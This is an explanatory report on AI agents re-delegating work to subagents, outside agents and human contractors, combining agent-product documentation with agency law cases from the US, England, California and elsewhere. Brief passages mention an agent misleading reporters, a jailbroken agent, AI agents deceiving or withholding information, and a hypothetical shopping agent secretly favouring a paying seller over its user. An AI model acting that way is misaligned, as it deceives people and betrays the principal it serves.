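# When AI agents may re-delegate tasks to other agents or to human contractors

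## What does it mean for an AI agent to re-delegate a task?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions toward a goal with limited supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent re-delegates when it passes all or part of a task its principal gave it to other AI systems or to a person. Lawyers call this subdelegation when a human agent does it, and agency law prohibits doing it without authority.

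Much re-delegation happens inside a single product. One AI agent, the orchestrator, divides the job and starts other AI agents, called subagents, to do the parts. It then combines their results. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this way of working, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it. The orchestrator starts subagents with a special tool, which it may not use at all in a given session, or may use once or in several successive batches. The user doesn't have to ask it to delegate. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the model (Claude) delegates on its own when a task matches the description of an available subagent, according to *Create custom subagents* in the product's documentation.

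### A meeting for 40 people

For example, a user might ask an AI agent to organise a two-day meeting for 40 people on a fixed budget. The user names the city and dates, attaches the guest list, and gives the agent a mailbox to write from and a card to pay with. The work takes about ten steps, and a helper on any of them would need something from the agent.

| Step | What a helper would need |
|---|---|
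| 1. Compare venues | City, dates, headcount, the sum available |
| 2. Get quotes from the shortlisted venues and bargain | Permission to write in the user's name; the most the user will pay |
| 3. Sign the venue contract and pay the deposit | Power to commit the user; money |
| 4. Invite the guests and track replies | Names and addresses; access to the mailbox |
| 5. Collect dietary and access needs | Health information about guests |
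| 6. Book hotel rooms | Names, arrival dates, the card |
| 7. Order the catering | Final numbers, dietary notes, money |
| 8. Draw up the programme and approach speakers | A grasp of what the meeting is for |
| 9. Check the invoices against the budget | Invoices and card statements |
| 10. Send a courier to the venue with the badges | An address, a fee, 40 printed names |

The example is only slightly ahead of what agents have already done. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, describes an experiment in which AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. After weeks of emailing venues, the agents drew 23 people to a gathering in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. They had made the website and the RSVP form and recruited an MC. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, from March 2026, a journalist described an email from an agent called Gaskell about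 a networking event that seven AI agents were organising under three human overseers. Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. The people behind the event bear the consequences of such a mistake, whichever of the seven agents made it.

### Handing over a task and calling a tool

Almost every step in the table also involves ordinary software, such as when the agent looks up train times, adds a column of prices or puts a date in a calendar. These are tool calls, and if they counted as re-delegation, an agent could hardly do anything without re-delegating. The A2A Project, which develops a protocol through which AI agents communicate, distinguishes tools from agents in *A2A and MCP*. The paper describes a tool as something that takes well-defined inputs, returns well-defined outputs and often finishes in one exchange, as a calculator or a weather lookup does. It describes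 an agent as something that reasons, plans, keeps track of a longer exchange and behaves less predictably.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, looks instead at what passes between the parties. It treats delegation as more than dividing up a task, because delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. Its full definition adds a sequence of decisions about who does what, clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some means for the parties to trust each other. This describes delegation done well, hence "intelligent" in the title. An agent that hands over the guest list with a one-line instruction and no boundaries has delegated badly, but it has still delegated, and the question of the user's consent remains. The paper mostly uses "re-delegate" for moving a task from one helper to another,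 and "sub-delegate" for passing on part of it.

Tomašev and colleagues also set a lower limit on delegation. They presume a task more complex than a system subroutine would handle, and they describe a "complexity floor" for tasks that are unimportant, certain and short. An agent may as well do these directly, because negotiating and checking a handoff could take more effort than the task is worth. The floor is an incomplete guide to consent because it considers overhead but not how sensitive the data is, which they list as a separate property of tasks. Sending one guest's allergy to an outside menu-planning service takes a second and hardly affects whether the meeting succeeds, but the guest might still mind.

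A workable test for re-delegation is whether the recipient has anything to decide. An AI system that the agent asks for three suitable venues has to work out what "suitable" means, while a calendar program that enters a date has no such decision to make. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a description of a personal-agent system, the orchestrator gives a subagent its task in ordinary language, and the subagent interprets it according to its own persona and context, so some judgement passes to the subagent along with the work. The distinction is not sharp, though. The A2A Project acknowledges that an agent may offer some of its skills as a tool, in which case the caller sees a structured form to fill in and may not know that another agent is reading it.

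### Four kinds of recipient

A person can delegate a task to an AI agent, and an AI agent can delegate a task to another agent or to a person. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the literature has mostly discussed people delegating to AI. Re-delegation covers the other two cases. The recipient may be a copy of the same model, a different model under the same operator (the company or person that runs the agent), an agent that somebody else runs, or a human contractor.

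The things an agent hands over with a task vary. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes each handoff as a transfer of goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to the next. For the meeting, context means private data about the guests, and authority means permissions, money and the power to commit the user to a contract.

A copy of the same model is the closest thing to the agent itself. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. It also inherits that conversation's permission rules and most of its tools, unless somebody has narrowed them. If the meeting agent worked the same way, a copy could have access to the mailbox and the card from the start. But unless the copy is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, it starts without the conversation history and works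 from a message in which Claude summarises the task. If that summary leaves out the user's early remark that two of the guests must not stay in the same hotel, the copy that books the rooms will probably never learn of it. Anthropic also withholds from most subagents the tool for asking the user questions, though requests for permission still reach the user.

When an agent gives a task to a fork of itself, it is nearly right to say that the agent is only thinking for longer and that the fork is not a separate recipient. There is reason to doubt this for other copies, because in *SemaClaw* the orchestrator gets back only the result and none of the reasoning behind it. *SemaClaw* presents this as an advantage, since it keeps the orchestrator's working memory clear, but it also means that the orchestrator reports to the user on work it did not observe.

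When an agent re-delegates to a different model under the same operator, the new model may have exactly the same data and permissions but different competence. Anthropic lists cost control among the uses of subagents, since they can run on faster, cheaper models, and Claude can choose the model when it starts a subagent. A user who chose a strong model to organise the meeting may therefore have a weaker one writing to the guests. If the operator rents the weaker model from another company, the guest list may also go to that company's servers.

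An outside agent belongs to another business. The A2A protocol exists for this case. Google and other companies launched it in April 2025, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. The A2A Project describes the agents the protocol connects as independent and "often opaque", and gives the example of a travel-planning agent that coordinates with separate agents for flights, hotels and activities. For the meeting, a hotel group's booking agent would receive the guests' names, their arrival dates and a means of payment. If the meeting agent accepts a non-refundable rate from the booking agent, the user has probably bought the rooms. The booking agent may also have its own suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal C to A.

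A delegator need not hand over all of its permissions or money. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent, in which the agent may give portions of its authority to another agent. The limits on a grant can be exact. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice, the accountable owner, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. The payment protocol AP2 uses signed "mandates" that authorise an agent to spend on a principal's behalf, which Tomašev and colleagues see as a way to cap the principal's losses. Engineers call the narrowing of permissions at each handoff "attenuation".

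A human contractor, meaning a person who takes on part of a task from or through an AI agent, can do physical steps that the agent can't, such as carrying the badges across town. The courier gets an address, a fee and 40 printed names. A freelancer who negotiates with the venue gets much more, including the highest price the user will pay, and might commit the user to a deal over the phone. An operator can cancel a contractor's password afterwards, but the contractor may still remember private information such as the guest list. Delegation can also affect the contractor. Tomašev and colleagues complain that current delegation from AI systems to people ignores human welfare, and they cite research linking algorithmic management, as used by ride-hailing firms, to stress and lower job quality.

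### What the user left unsaid

The instruction for the meeting contains a goal, a headcount and a spending limit, but does not mention helpers. The user has not told the agent whether a second AI system may read the guests' dietary notes, or whether a hotel group's agent may hold the card. The user must have assumed that somebody else would carry the badges, since the agent cannot, but would be more surprised to learn that a freelancer had settled the venue contract by telephone. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, connects such vague instructions with the agent's greater discretion over how to carry them out. The study focuses less on what authority users transfer than on whether agents use it as users expect.

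Tomašev and colleagues distinguish strict execution of a narrow task from open-ended delegation, in which the agent has authority to break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. Organising a meeting is plainly open-ended. But they treat choosing who else does the work as a further power, "delegating the act of delegation itself", which the user never explicitly granted. It is much harder to say whether the user granted it by implication, since one could argue that anyone who asks for a whole meeting has agreed to whatever division of labour it requires.

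An agent can start subagents that nobody chose. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude can start a general-purpose subagent even when an application's developer has defined none. In Claude Code, subagents can start other subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. Claude normally cannot start another while 20 are running, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. OpenClaw, the software on which Gaskell ran, allows five layers by default, according to its documentation, *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Claude Code lists running subagents in a panel, so a user can follow some of this, but the panel would not show whom a hotel group's agent passed the booking to.

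Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, uses the term "background delegation" for processes that run continuously with little direct attention from the user. He argues that passively using a system or accepting a platform's general terms does not count as authorisation, and that users must be able to determine which activities they delegate. This standard concerns legitimacy, not what the law requires. It is demanding because users can hardly make decisions about helpers they don't know exist. The user in the example chose one agent, perhaps carefully. But a copy of that agent may have drawn up the venue shortlist, a cheaper model may have written the invitations, a hotel group's system may have arranged the rooms, and a stranger may be holding the guest list at the door, all without the user being told.

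## What does agency law say about agents who pass work on?

If the user in the example had hired a human event planner, the rule against unauthorised subdelegation would have filled the gap in the instruction. Lawyers know this rule by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). Courts developed it for people and firms, and whether it covers software is a separate question.

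According to Legal Guide's *Liability and Delegation*, a summary of Irish law that also draws on English textbooks, the law presumes that an agent will do the work personally. This rule comes from the way people choose agents. A user who picks a planner for her skill and honesty has formed no view of the freelancer the planner might bring in. Courts are unlikely to infer permission to delegate where the principal placed personal confidence in the agent.

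An agent who delegates without authority can lose its commission. In *John McCann & Co v Pow*, an English case summarised by the surveyors' information service isurv, a second firm of estate agents sent a buyer to a property, but the buyer told the owner he had come privately, so the owner assumed that no commission was due. The owner's own agents claimed their commission anyway, on the ground that the second firm had acted as their subagent. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because an estate agent holds a position of discretion and trust and has no implied authority to appoint a subagent. It also rejected the agents' argument that the second firm had only ministerial duties, meaning duties that require no significant judgment.

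The maxim is not an absolute ban, despite its wording. Willis calls it "at most a rule of construction" in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, an article mainly about officials who hold powers under a statute. Such a rule helps a court interpret an instruction that leaves a point open, and it gives way to evidence that the principal meant something else. Most disputes therefore depend on what the principal authorised.

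### Actual, implied and apparent authority

The main American account of authority is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). A Restatement is a systematic summary of judge-made law but does not have the force of a statute. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott credits the three Restatements of agency with making agency law more uniform across the American states, and compares their standing to leading treatises in other fields.

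Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the agent to take the action. A planner who had permission in March to use a freelancer may have lost that permission by May if something has happened since then that should make her realize the principal would no longer agree.

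Actual authority is express where the principal has stated it. The rest is implied, and includes acts that the Restatement calls "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains this phrase with simple cases. A driver sent across the country with a parcel may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but a lawyer whom a client had engaged for tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form. A court asks how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the instruction, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

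Appointing a helper can be one of these implied acts. Legal Guide lists several situations in which courts readily find permission. The work may be routine enough that any competent person could do it. Delegating it may be customary in the trade. An unforeseen emergency may leave no time to ask. The agent may also lack the legal or technical capacity to do the work alone. A company, for example, can act only through people, so a user who engages a planning company has accepted that its staff will do the work, but not necessarily that another company will. A principal who knows about a delegation and goes along with it may also lose the right to object afterwards, at least until giving reasonable notice.

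Apparent authority arises when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that somebody has authority to act for that principal. An agent cannot create it by making claims about itself. Otherwise, as Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* points out, anybody with some connection to a principal could commit that principal to a contract. Suppose the user writes to the venue that "the planner's team" will settle the terms, but privately tells the planner to bargain alone. The venue may rely on a deal with a member of the team, because it knew only of the letter. If the venue had heard about the team only from the planner, the user would have a good defense to the venue's claim.

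### Who is a legal subagent?

Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent agreed to perform for the principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. Software developers use the word more broadly, so this report uses "legal subagent" for the Restatement's meaning.

Under the Restatement, a legal subagent has two agency relationships, one with the appointing agent and one with the original principal. DeMott explains that the subagent therefore takes on the duties that the appointing agent owes to the principal, and also owes loyalty to the appointing agent. In her example, a brokerage firm is the client's agent, and the employees who execute the client's trades are the firm's subagents.

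These duties can exist without a written agreement. In *Veleron Holding v. Morgan Stanley*, which DeMott describes, a lender had engaged an investment bank to dispose of a shareholder's stock if necessary. The shareholder complained that the bank had used confidential information about the loan to bet against the stock. The court held that the lender's duty of confidentiality to the shareholder could bind the bank as the lender's subagent, although the bank had signed no confidentiality agreement. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who gets the guest list from the planner may owe the user confidentiality without having signed anything.

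Many people who help with a task are not legal subagents. An agency exists only where somebody agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A hotel that sells the planner 20 rooms acts for itself. If the user separately hires an accountant to check the invoices, the accountant and the planner are coagents, meaning they share a principal and neither appointed the other. The planner is not responsible for the accountant's mistakes merely because they work on the same meeting.

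Section 3.15 allows an agent to appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Elsewhere, the Restatement requires agents to act only within their *actual* authority. A planner with only apparent authority can therefore make an appointment that outsiders may rely on, while breaching her duty to the user. The venue keeps its contract, but DeMott notes that an agent who oversteps in this way must make good the principal's loss, so the user has a claim against the planner.

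### California's four exceptions

DeMott counts seven American states that have put many of the general rules of agency into legislation. One of them is California, which has replaced the open question of authority with a closed list. *Civil Code section 2349*, which the website Public.Law last verified in December 2025, permits an agent to delegate powers to another person in four cases, "and in no others":

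1. The act is purely mechanical.
2. The agent cannot perform the act, and the subagent can lawfully perform it.
3. It is the usage of the place to delegate such powers.
4. The principal has specially authorised the delegation.

A principal can close off all four by specially forbidding delegation.

The second case is the hardest to interpret. It plainly covers legal obstacles, so a planner with no driving licence could hire a driver to fetch a speaker from the airport. It is less clear how far it covers practical obstacles, because the code refers to acts "such as the agent cannot himself, and the sub-agent can lawfully perform", and "lawfully" may apply to both halves of the phrase or only to the second. If it applies only to the second, a planner who is in another city on the day could send somebody in her place, but a planner who is merely busy could hardly do so under either reading.

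Under section 2350, reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 2349-2351*, an agent who employs a subagent without authority becomes the subagent's principal, and the original principal "has no connection with" the subagent. If the planner had no right to bring in a freelancer, the freelancer works for the planner alone and must seek payment from the planner. The user need not honour what the freelancer agreed with the venue, unless the user later approves it or led the venue to believe that the freelancer had authority.

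Under section 2351, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does. If the user had authorised the freelancer and the freelancer had signed the venue contract, the venue's contract would be with the user, and the venue could not hold the planner responsible for the freelancer's acts. This is consistent with the Restatement's rule that the appointing agent answers for the subagent, because that rule concerns what the agent owes the principal, not third persons. The planner could therefore still have to answer to the user for the freelancer's conduct.

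### A telegram with wide discretion

California's Supreme Court applied section 2349 in *Dingley v. McDonald*. A bank in Spokane had a claim against the failed Pacific Bank of San Francisco. In April 1896 its cashier telegraphed W. H. Chickering, a San Francisco attorney, asking him to investigate the claim and "act as you deem best, without consulting us further". Chickering thought a separate lawsuit would cost too much for the amount at stake. Instead, he assigned the claim to a man named Dingley, who was to collect for several other creditors as well. Dingley sued the Pacific Bank's stockholders in May and won at trial, but lost on appeal because Chickering had no power to assign the claim.

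The court accepted that the telegram gave Chickering very broad powers, including the power to sue in the bank's name and perhaps to settle the claim. But he had handed control of the lawsuit to Dingley, who brought it through his own attorneys, and so far as the record showed, Chickering had no say in it. The court took "purely mechanical" to mean that the delegation carries no discretionary authority. Bringing a lawsuit did not qualify, since whoever brings it must decide how to run it. Nobody had proved a custom in San Francisco of assigning claims in this way, and the court would not assume one. The bank had not specially authorised Chickering to delegate either.

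The court read "act as you deem best" as evidence of the bank's trust in Chickering's own ability and integrity, which he could not transfer. Many people would instead read the phrase as permission to do whatever the job requires, including calling in others. On the court's view, an agent given more discretion has less basis for inferring permission to pass the work on. The argument is good when the principal knows the agent's abilities and chose the agent for them. It is weaker when the principal wanted a result and cared little who produced it, and the court left some room for such cases. The court mentioned earlier decisions in which urgent necessity or usage had justified an implied power to assign a claim, but found no evidence of either here.

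The Spokane bank tried to fix the problem by ratifying the assignment in February 1897, nine months after the suit began. The court held that this settled matters among the bank, Chickering and Dingley, but could not take away a defence that the stockholder had when Dingley sued him. Singapore Law Watch describes similar limits in the common law. A principal must ratify the whole of a transaction within a reasonable time, and cannot use ratification to remove rights that others have already acquired. An agent who delegates before getting permission therefore depends on the principal's willingness to ratify, and sometimes ratification comes too late to be fully effective.

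The Restatement might have led to the same result, although it has no closed list. DeMott observes that courts in states with codes often reach the same outcomes as courts applying the common law. California's closed list is more likely to matter where permission is clear from the circumstances but fits none of its four cases. Under the Restatement, any kind of implied permission is enough, while section 2349 requires the principal to have authorised the delegation "specially".

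### Can the principal sue the subagent?

In English law, by contrast, a subagent is generally liable only to the agent who appointed them, according to Legal Guide. The principal has a claim against the agent, who in turn has a claim against the subagent. To sue the subagent on a contract, the principal must have a direct contractual relationship with them, known as "privity".

The Court of Appeal found such a relationship in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878). De Bussche, an English shipowner, had sent the steamer *Columbine* to Gilman and Co., merchants in China and Japan, with instructions to sell it for at least 90,000 dollars. Alt, a merchant in Japan, offered to find a buyer there. Gilman appointed him with De Bussche's approval, and De Bussche corresponded with one of Alt's managers about the sale. Alt reported that it was hard to get cash for the ship and suggested buying it himself. He paid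 90,000 dollars and resold it to a Japanese prince for 160,000.

The dates counted against Alt because he signed an agreement with the prince's officers on 24 February 1869, and the court could find no definite arrangement for his own purchase until after 18 March. In June, when the resale was complete, De Bussche learned what had happened. The court described this as one of the "special cases" in which privity arises between a principal and a subagent, so Alt owed De Bussche the same duties as if De Bussche had employed him directly, and had to hand over his profit.

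Half a century later, a textile company was less successful in *Calico Printers' Association v. Barclays Bank and Anglo-Palestine Company* (1930). The company had shipped goods to Beirut and asked Barclays to collect payment through a foreign bank that the company had chosen. It also asked Barclays to do its best to have the goods stored and insured against fire. Barclays instructed the foreign bank to insure them if the buyers refused to pay. A fire destroyed the goods before anyone had paid for or insured them.

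Lloyd's Law Reports (1931) record the trial judge's finding that the foreign bank had been negligent, either in failing to insure the goods or in failing to tell Barclays about the situation. But the company's claim against the foreign bank failed because there was no privity between them. Its claim against Barclays also failed, because Barclays' terms excluded all liability for collections and for the insurance of the goods. The company, which owned the goods, therefore recovered nothing at trial, and it appealed only against the ruling in favour of Barclays.

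According to the case summary *Calico Printers Association v Barclays Bank Limited*, Mr Justice Wright held that a principal has a contract with a subagent only if the principal authorised the agent to create one. It is not enough that the principal expected a subagent to do part of the work, because authority to create the contract is "a very different matter requiring precise proof". The Commercial Court still followed this approach in *Grosvenor Casinos Ltd v National Bank of Abu Dhabi* (2008), holding that the standard international rules for bank collections did not create privity of contract between the principal and the collecting bank.

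*De Bussche* and *Calico* are not easy to reconcile, since the textile company chose its foreign bank while De Bussche only approved of Alt. One difference is that De Bussche dealt directly with Alt's firm over the sale. Another is that he sued to recover a hidden profit, while the textile company sought compensation for carelessness.

A modern case supports the idea that the law treats hidden profits more strictly. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Accidia Foundation v Simon C Dickinson Ltd* (2010), the owner of a valuable drawing engaged one dealer to sell it, and that dealer asked another to find a buyer. According to CaseMine's summary of the judgment, *Accidia Foundation v. Simon C Dickinson Ltd*, the second dealer sold the drawing for 7 million dollars and kept 1 million as a commission without the owner's knowledge. The second dealer argued that this was customary in the art market.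 The judge found no established custom that allowed an undisclosed commission without the owner's informed consent, and ordered the dealer to account for the million, less about 200,000 dollars for its work and costs.

The Restatement avoids much of this difficulty by treating every legal subagent as the principal's agent too, so an American principal does not have to prove a separate contract with the subagent to be owed duties. In England, a principal who expects the agent to use helpers, and even names them, may still have a claim only against the agent, and that claim is of little use if the agent's terms exclude it.

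### Stricter and looser versions of the rule

The rule is stricter for holders of a power of attorney than for ordinary agents. A power of attorney is a document that authorises somebody to act in the signer's name, often in case the signer becomes too ill to manage their own affairs. *Secretarial practice*, an old English manual, states the traditional position that the holder may not appoint a substitute unless the document expressly allows it. Even then, the substitute may not appoint another unless the document also allows that.

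The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, also requires an express grant before the holder may delegate. General wording is not enough to let the holder delegate, make gifts, or change who will receive the signer's insurance. The strictness makes sense because a signer who has lost capacity can't notice or dismiss an unsuitable substitute.

Trust law has moved in the opposite direction, toward allowing delegation. Older law required trustees to do personally whatever they reasonably could, which became awkward when sensible investment required specialists. Under the Uniform Trust Code, another American model law, a trustee may delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate, without the beneficiaries' consent. The trustee must take reasonable care when choosing the agent, setting the scope and terms of the work, and periodically reviewing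 the agent's performance. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's mistakes, although the agent owes the trust a duty of care.

German law distinguishes transferring a task from using a helper more sharply than English-speaking lawyers do. Section 664 of the Civil Code (BGB) governs mandates, which are agreements to handle somebody's affairs without pay. In case of doubt, the person who accepted the mandate may not transfer it to a third party. If the principal allowed the transfer, the person who made it is liable only for fault in making it, such as choosing somebody plainly unsuitable. But a person who keeps the task and uses a helper is liable for the helper's fault as for their own.

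Whether an agent remains liable after delegating work can depend on whether it transferred the work or only got help with it, as the Australian case of *S. A. Joseph and Rickard Ltd. v. Lindley* (1905) shows. In 1903 a group of maize importers formed a combine and appointed a committee to sell their maize and share out the proceeds. The rules at first allowed the committee to delegate its executive and financial work to a firm, but five days later the members made this mandatory by changing "may" to "shall". A general meeting then approved an agreement under which the firm of W. & A. McArthur accepted all the financial responsibilities that the rules imposed. When one member claimed about £637 that it was still owed, McArthur replied that the member owed it money on other business. The member sued the committee instead. The High Court held that the committee's liability had ended when the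 firm took over with the members' consent.

Consent can therefore limit a principal's right to hold an agent responsible, which gives the agent a reason to ask for the broadest form of consent. A user who lets the planner bring in a freelancer for the venue negotiations can still hold the planner responsible if they go badly. But if the user agrees that a conference company will take over the meeting and everything the planner owed, the user may be able to sue only the conference company.

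## Does agency law apply when the agent is software?

On the orthodox view, software cannot be an agent in law, because agency is a relation between persons. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and an instrument can be neither a principal nor an agent. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, a textbook chapter for American law students, also writes that an agent may be a human being or an organisation but not a machine or program, "even when serving an intermediary function". He calls "electronic agent", a term used in a model law on computer contracts, an oxymoron. The software industry's use of the word "agent" does not change this, since courts look at the actual relationship, not the label the parties gave it.

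Software can't be an agent in the legal sense because it lacks legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. A legislature or a court would have to grant it that status, however capable the software became. The requirement that an agent consent is less of an obstacle, because the law judges consent by outward behaviour. In one of Kleinberger's examples, a landowner writes to a man asking him to act as her broker, and he consents by putting a "For Sale" sign on the land. An AI agent that is told to organise a meeting and starts writing to venues has outwardly done much the same.

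A Canadian tribunal has already rejected one attempt to treat software as a separate party. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available, which the airline then refused to honour. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed. The dispute concerned wrong information, not delegation, but it shows why Desai and Riedl oppose legal personality for software, which could let a company blame a program that has no money. They cite Chopra and White, who argued in 2011 that the law would eventually have to accept sufficiently independent software as a legal person.

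### A subagent is another tool, but a contractor is a person

A legal subagent is a person whom an agent appoints. When the meeting agent starts a copy of itself to compare venues, the copy is not a legal subagent, because it is not a person and the program that started it is not a legal agent. In law, the user has used one more program. The maxim against subdelegation does not forbid this, whether the agent starts one copy or 20, just as it does not forbid a human planner to open a second spreadsheet.

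This also takes some protection away from the user. If a human planner brings in a freelancer without authority, the user can often disown what the freelancer agreed with the venue. This is not possible when the user's own software made the deal, because there is no other person whose agreement the user can disown. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a partial substitute in ordinary commerce, where a bank or card company can often reverse a payment if the buyer believes the software exceeded its authority. A reversal would recover the venue deposit, but it would not decide whether the user had a contract with the venue.

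Unlike a program, a human contractor is a person and can therefore become somebody's agent. Kleinberger gives the example of Naomi, who is planning a trip to Alaska and asks her usual guide, Yoram, to find and hire a replacement. Yoram finds Dennis, Naomi approves him by email, and Yoram tells Dennis that he has the job. Naomi and Dennis are now principal and agent, although they have never spoken, because Yoram conveyed her consent to him. The result would probably be the same if Yoram were a program, since a program can also convey a message. Naomi would still be Dennis's principal, because a program cannot be anybody's principal.

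It is less clear what happens if the user never approved the contractor. The test is what a reasonable person in the contractor's position would have understood, and Kleinberger notes that even a reasonable misunderstanding can create an agency. A freelancer who gets an email from the user's own mailbox asking her to bargain with a venue for the user could reasonably conclude that the user wants her to. If a court treated the software's email as the user's act, the user would be the principal of somebody they had never heard of. The courier with the badges is a simpler case, since he is probably just selling a delivery. Who is liable for either of them if something goes wrong is a separate question.

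### When a company stands behind the software

Often a company runs the software rather than the user, and the company, as a legal person, can be the user's agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues against treating AI systems as legal agents. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, works through several arrangements. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to look up cheap flights has no legal agent, because the research does not affect any third party. Somebody who books through an airline's own AI agent is the airline's customer, on the other side of the transaction. In a hypothetical case, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch books to publishers, and the company is the author's legal agent.

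A company that offers to organise the user's meeting may be in LitAI's position. If so, the rule against unauthorised subdelegation applies between the user and the company. A company that starts 20 subagents on its own servers is still doing the work itself, with its own tools. If it leaves the venue negotiation to a second company's AI agent, it has arguably appointed the second company, and it would need authority to do that. On this reading, the legal test is whether the task has left the company that accepted it, regardless of how many programs worked on it.

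The company may deny that it is anybody's agent. Kleinberger says that courts consider such disclaimers but don't treat them as decisive. A contract can also reduce what an agent owes, which is a more practical difficulty. *Agents Aren't Agents* observes that AI providers' terms of service often cap their liability or send disputes to arbitration, so a user might prove that the company is an agent and still gain little.

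*Agents Aren't Agents* considers whether the company could be the agent and the AI system its legal subagent, and rejects this on two grounds. First, a legal subagent must be personally liable to the principal, and an AI system has no assets or freedom to lose. Second, a legal subagent must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it, whereas developers' instructions to AI systems override users' instructions for reasons of safety and security. The liability argument is weaker than it seems, because a penniless freelancer can still be a legal subagent, and in England subagents generally answer only to the agent who appointed them. The argument about priorities is better because it describes how developers deliberately build these systems. But neither argument is really needed while the law requires a subagent to be a person.

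### Filling the gaps in an instruction

Even if no program can legally be an agent, agency law might still help to interpret what a user wanted. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes the most developed case for using it this way. He combines agency law with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another and knows more than the other. His main example is an instruction to an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the kinds of transaction allowed, so the agent has to use discretion.

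Agency law already expects an agent to read such an instruction reasonably, and Kolt adds that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification. He suggests training AI agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about their principal's goals, because they would then ask more often. He acknowledges that asking burdens the user, and a user who has to approve every email to every venue might as well organise the meeting alone.

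Kolt also has the most to say about subagents. Using the example of AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could create other agents to help it, he asks when an AI agent should have authority to do this and whether it should be able to appoint people. Under the Restatement's rule for people, an agent needs good reason to believe that the principal consents to the appointment, except in an emergency. Kolt thinks this rule could possibly be adapted to AI agents. The emergency exception would probably be narrow, since software can message the user almost instantly, but it might still apply if the venue flooded while the user was asleep.

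He also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well, but leaves the question open. Under American agency law, a human subagent owes duties to the original principal too, which suggests that an AI subagent should report to both. But he doubts that conventional agency law can offer comprehensive solutions once AI agents widely delegate to other agents and to people.

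Older writing on agency law supports the view that software is a mere tool. In 2006, DeMott compared software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt replies that comparisons with a programmed machine are out of date, because AI agents can now deceive people and strategically withhold information from them. He is right about the technology, and this is a good reason to want rules about honesty, but these abilities do not make software a legal person.

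Riedl and Desai look in computer science for something that fills gaps in instructions, as implied authority does in law. Like a principal, a programmer can't list everything that should and should not be done. Computer scientists address this through value alignment, which is training meant to make a model behave acceptably in situations its instructions don't cover. Developers typically train a model first on examples of preferred answers and then against a second system that scores its outputs. They usually aim to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

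Riedl and Desai illustrate the law with an assistant who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The assistant probably has the authority to choose a $95 courier over the $75 post because the post has been unreliable lately. An assistant who spent $150 would exceed that authority and have to make up the extra $50. An AI agent could weigh the price against the risk of delay in the same way, but it could not pay the $50.

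Another difference matters more for re-delegation. Implied authority depends on what a particular principal would want, while alignment training gives a model general values that its developer chose. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500 and passes over the cheapest seller because another seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. The agent has put the developer's idea of harmlessness ahead of the user's interest in a low price. Similarly, training might teach a model to be careful with health data in general, but it would not reveal whether this user minds a freelancer seeing the guests' allergies.

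Riedl and Desai find a more serious gap in loyalty. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked instructions from the deploying platform above those from developers, and both above those from users. A shopping agent could therefore follow a secret instruction to buy from a favoured seller at $450 when another charges $425. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The same conflict could affect an agent's choice of helper, for example if an agent arranging a meeting sent every hotel booking to an outside agent whose owner paid for the referrals. Riedl and Desai consider only a single AI agent dealing with a seller and do not discuss subagents.

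Desai and Riedl's 2026 article is more explicit that agency law applies to software only by analogy. They use the law as a list of harms to avoid and ask what engineers can do about each one. They argue that a human agent extends the principal's legal personality, while software extends only what the principal can do. They therefore rely less on penalties than on technical controls such as APIs, which programs use to make requests of one another. A seller's API can require proof of identity and payment before it accepts an order, whatever the AI agent was trying to do.

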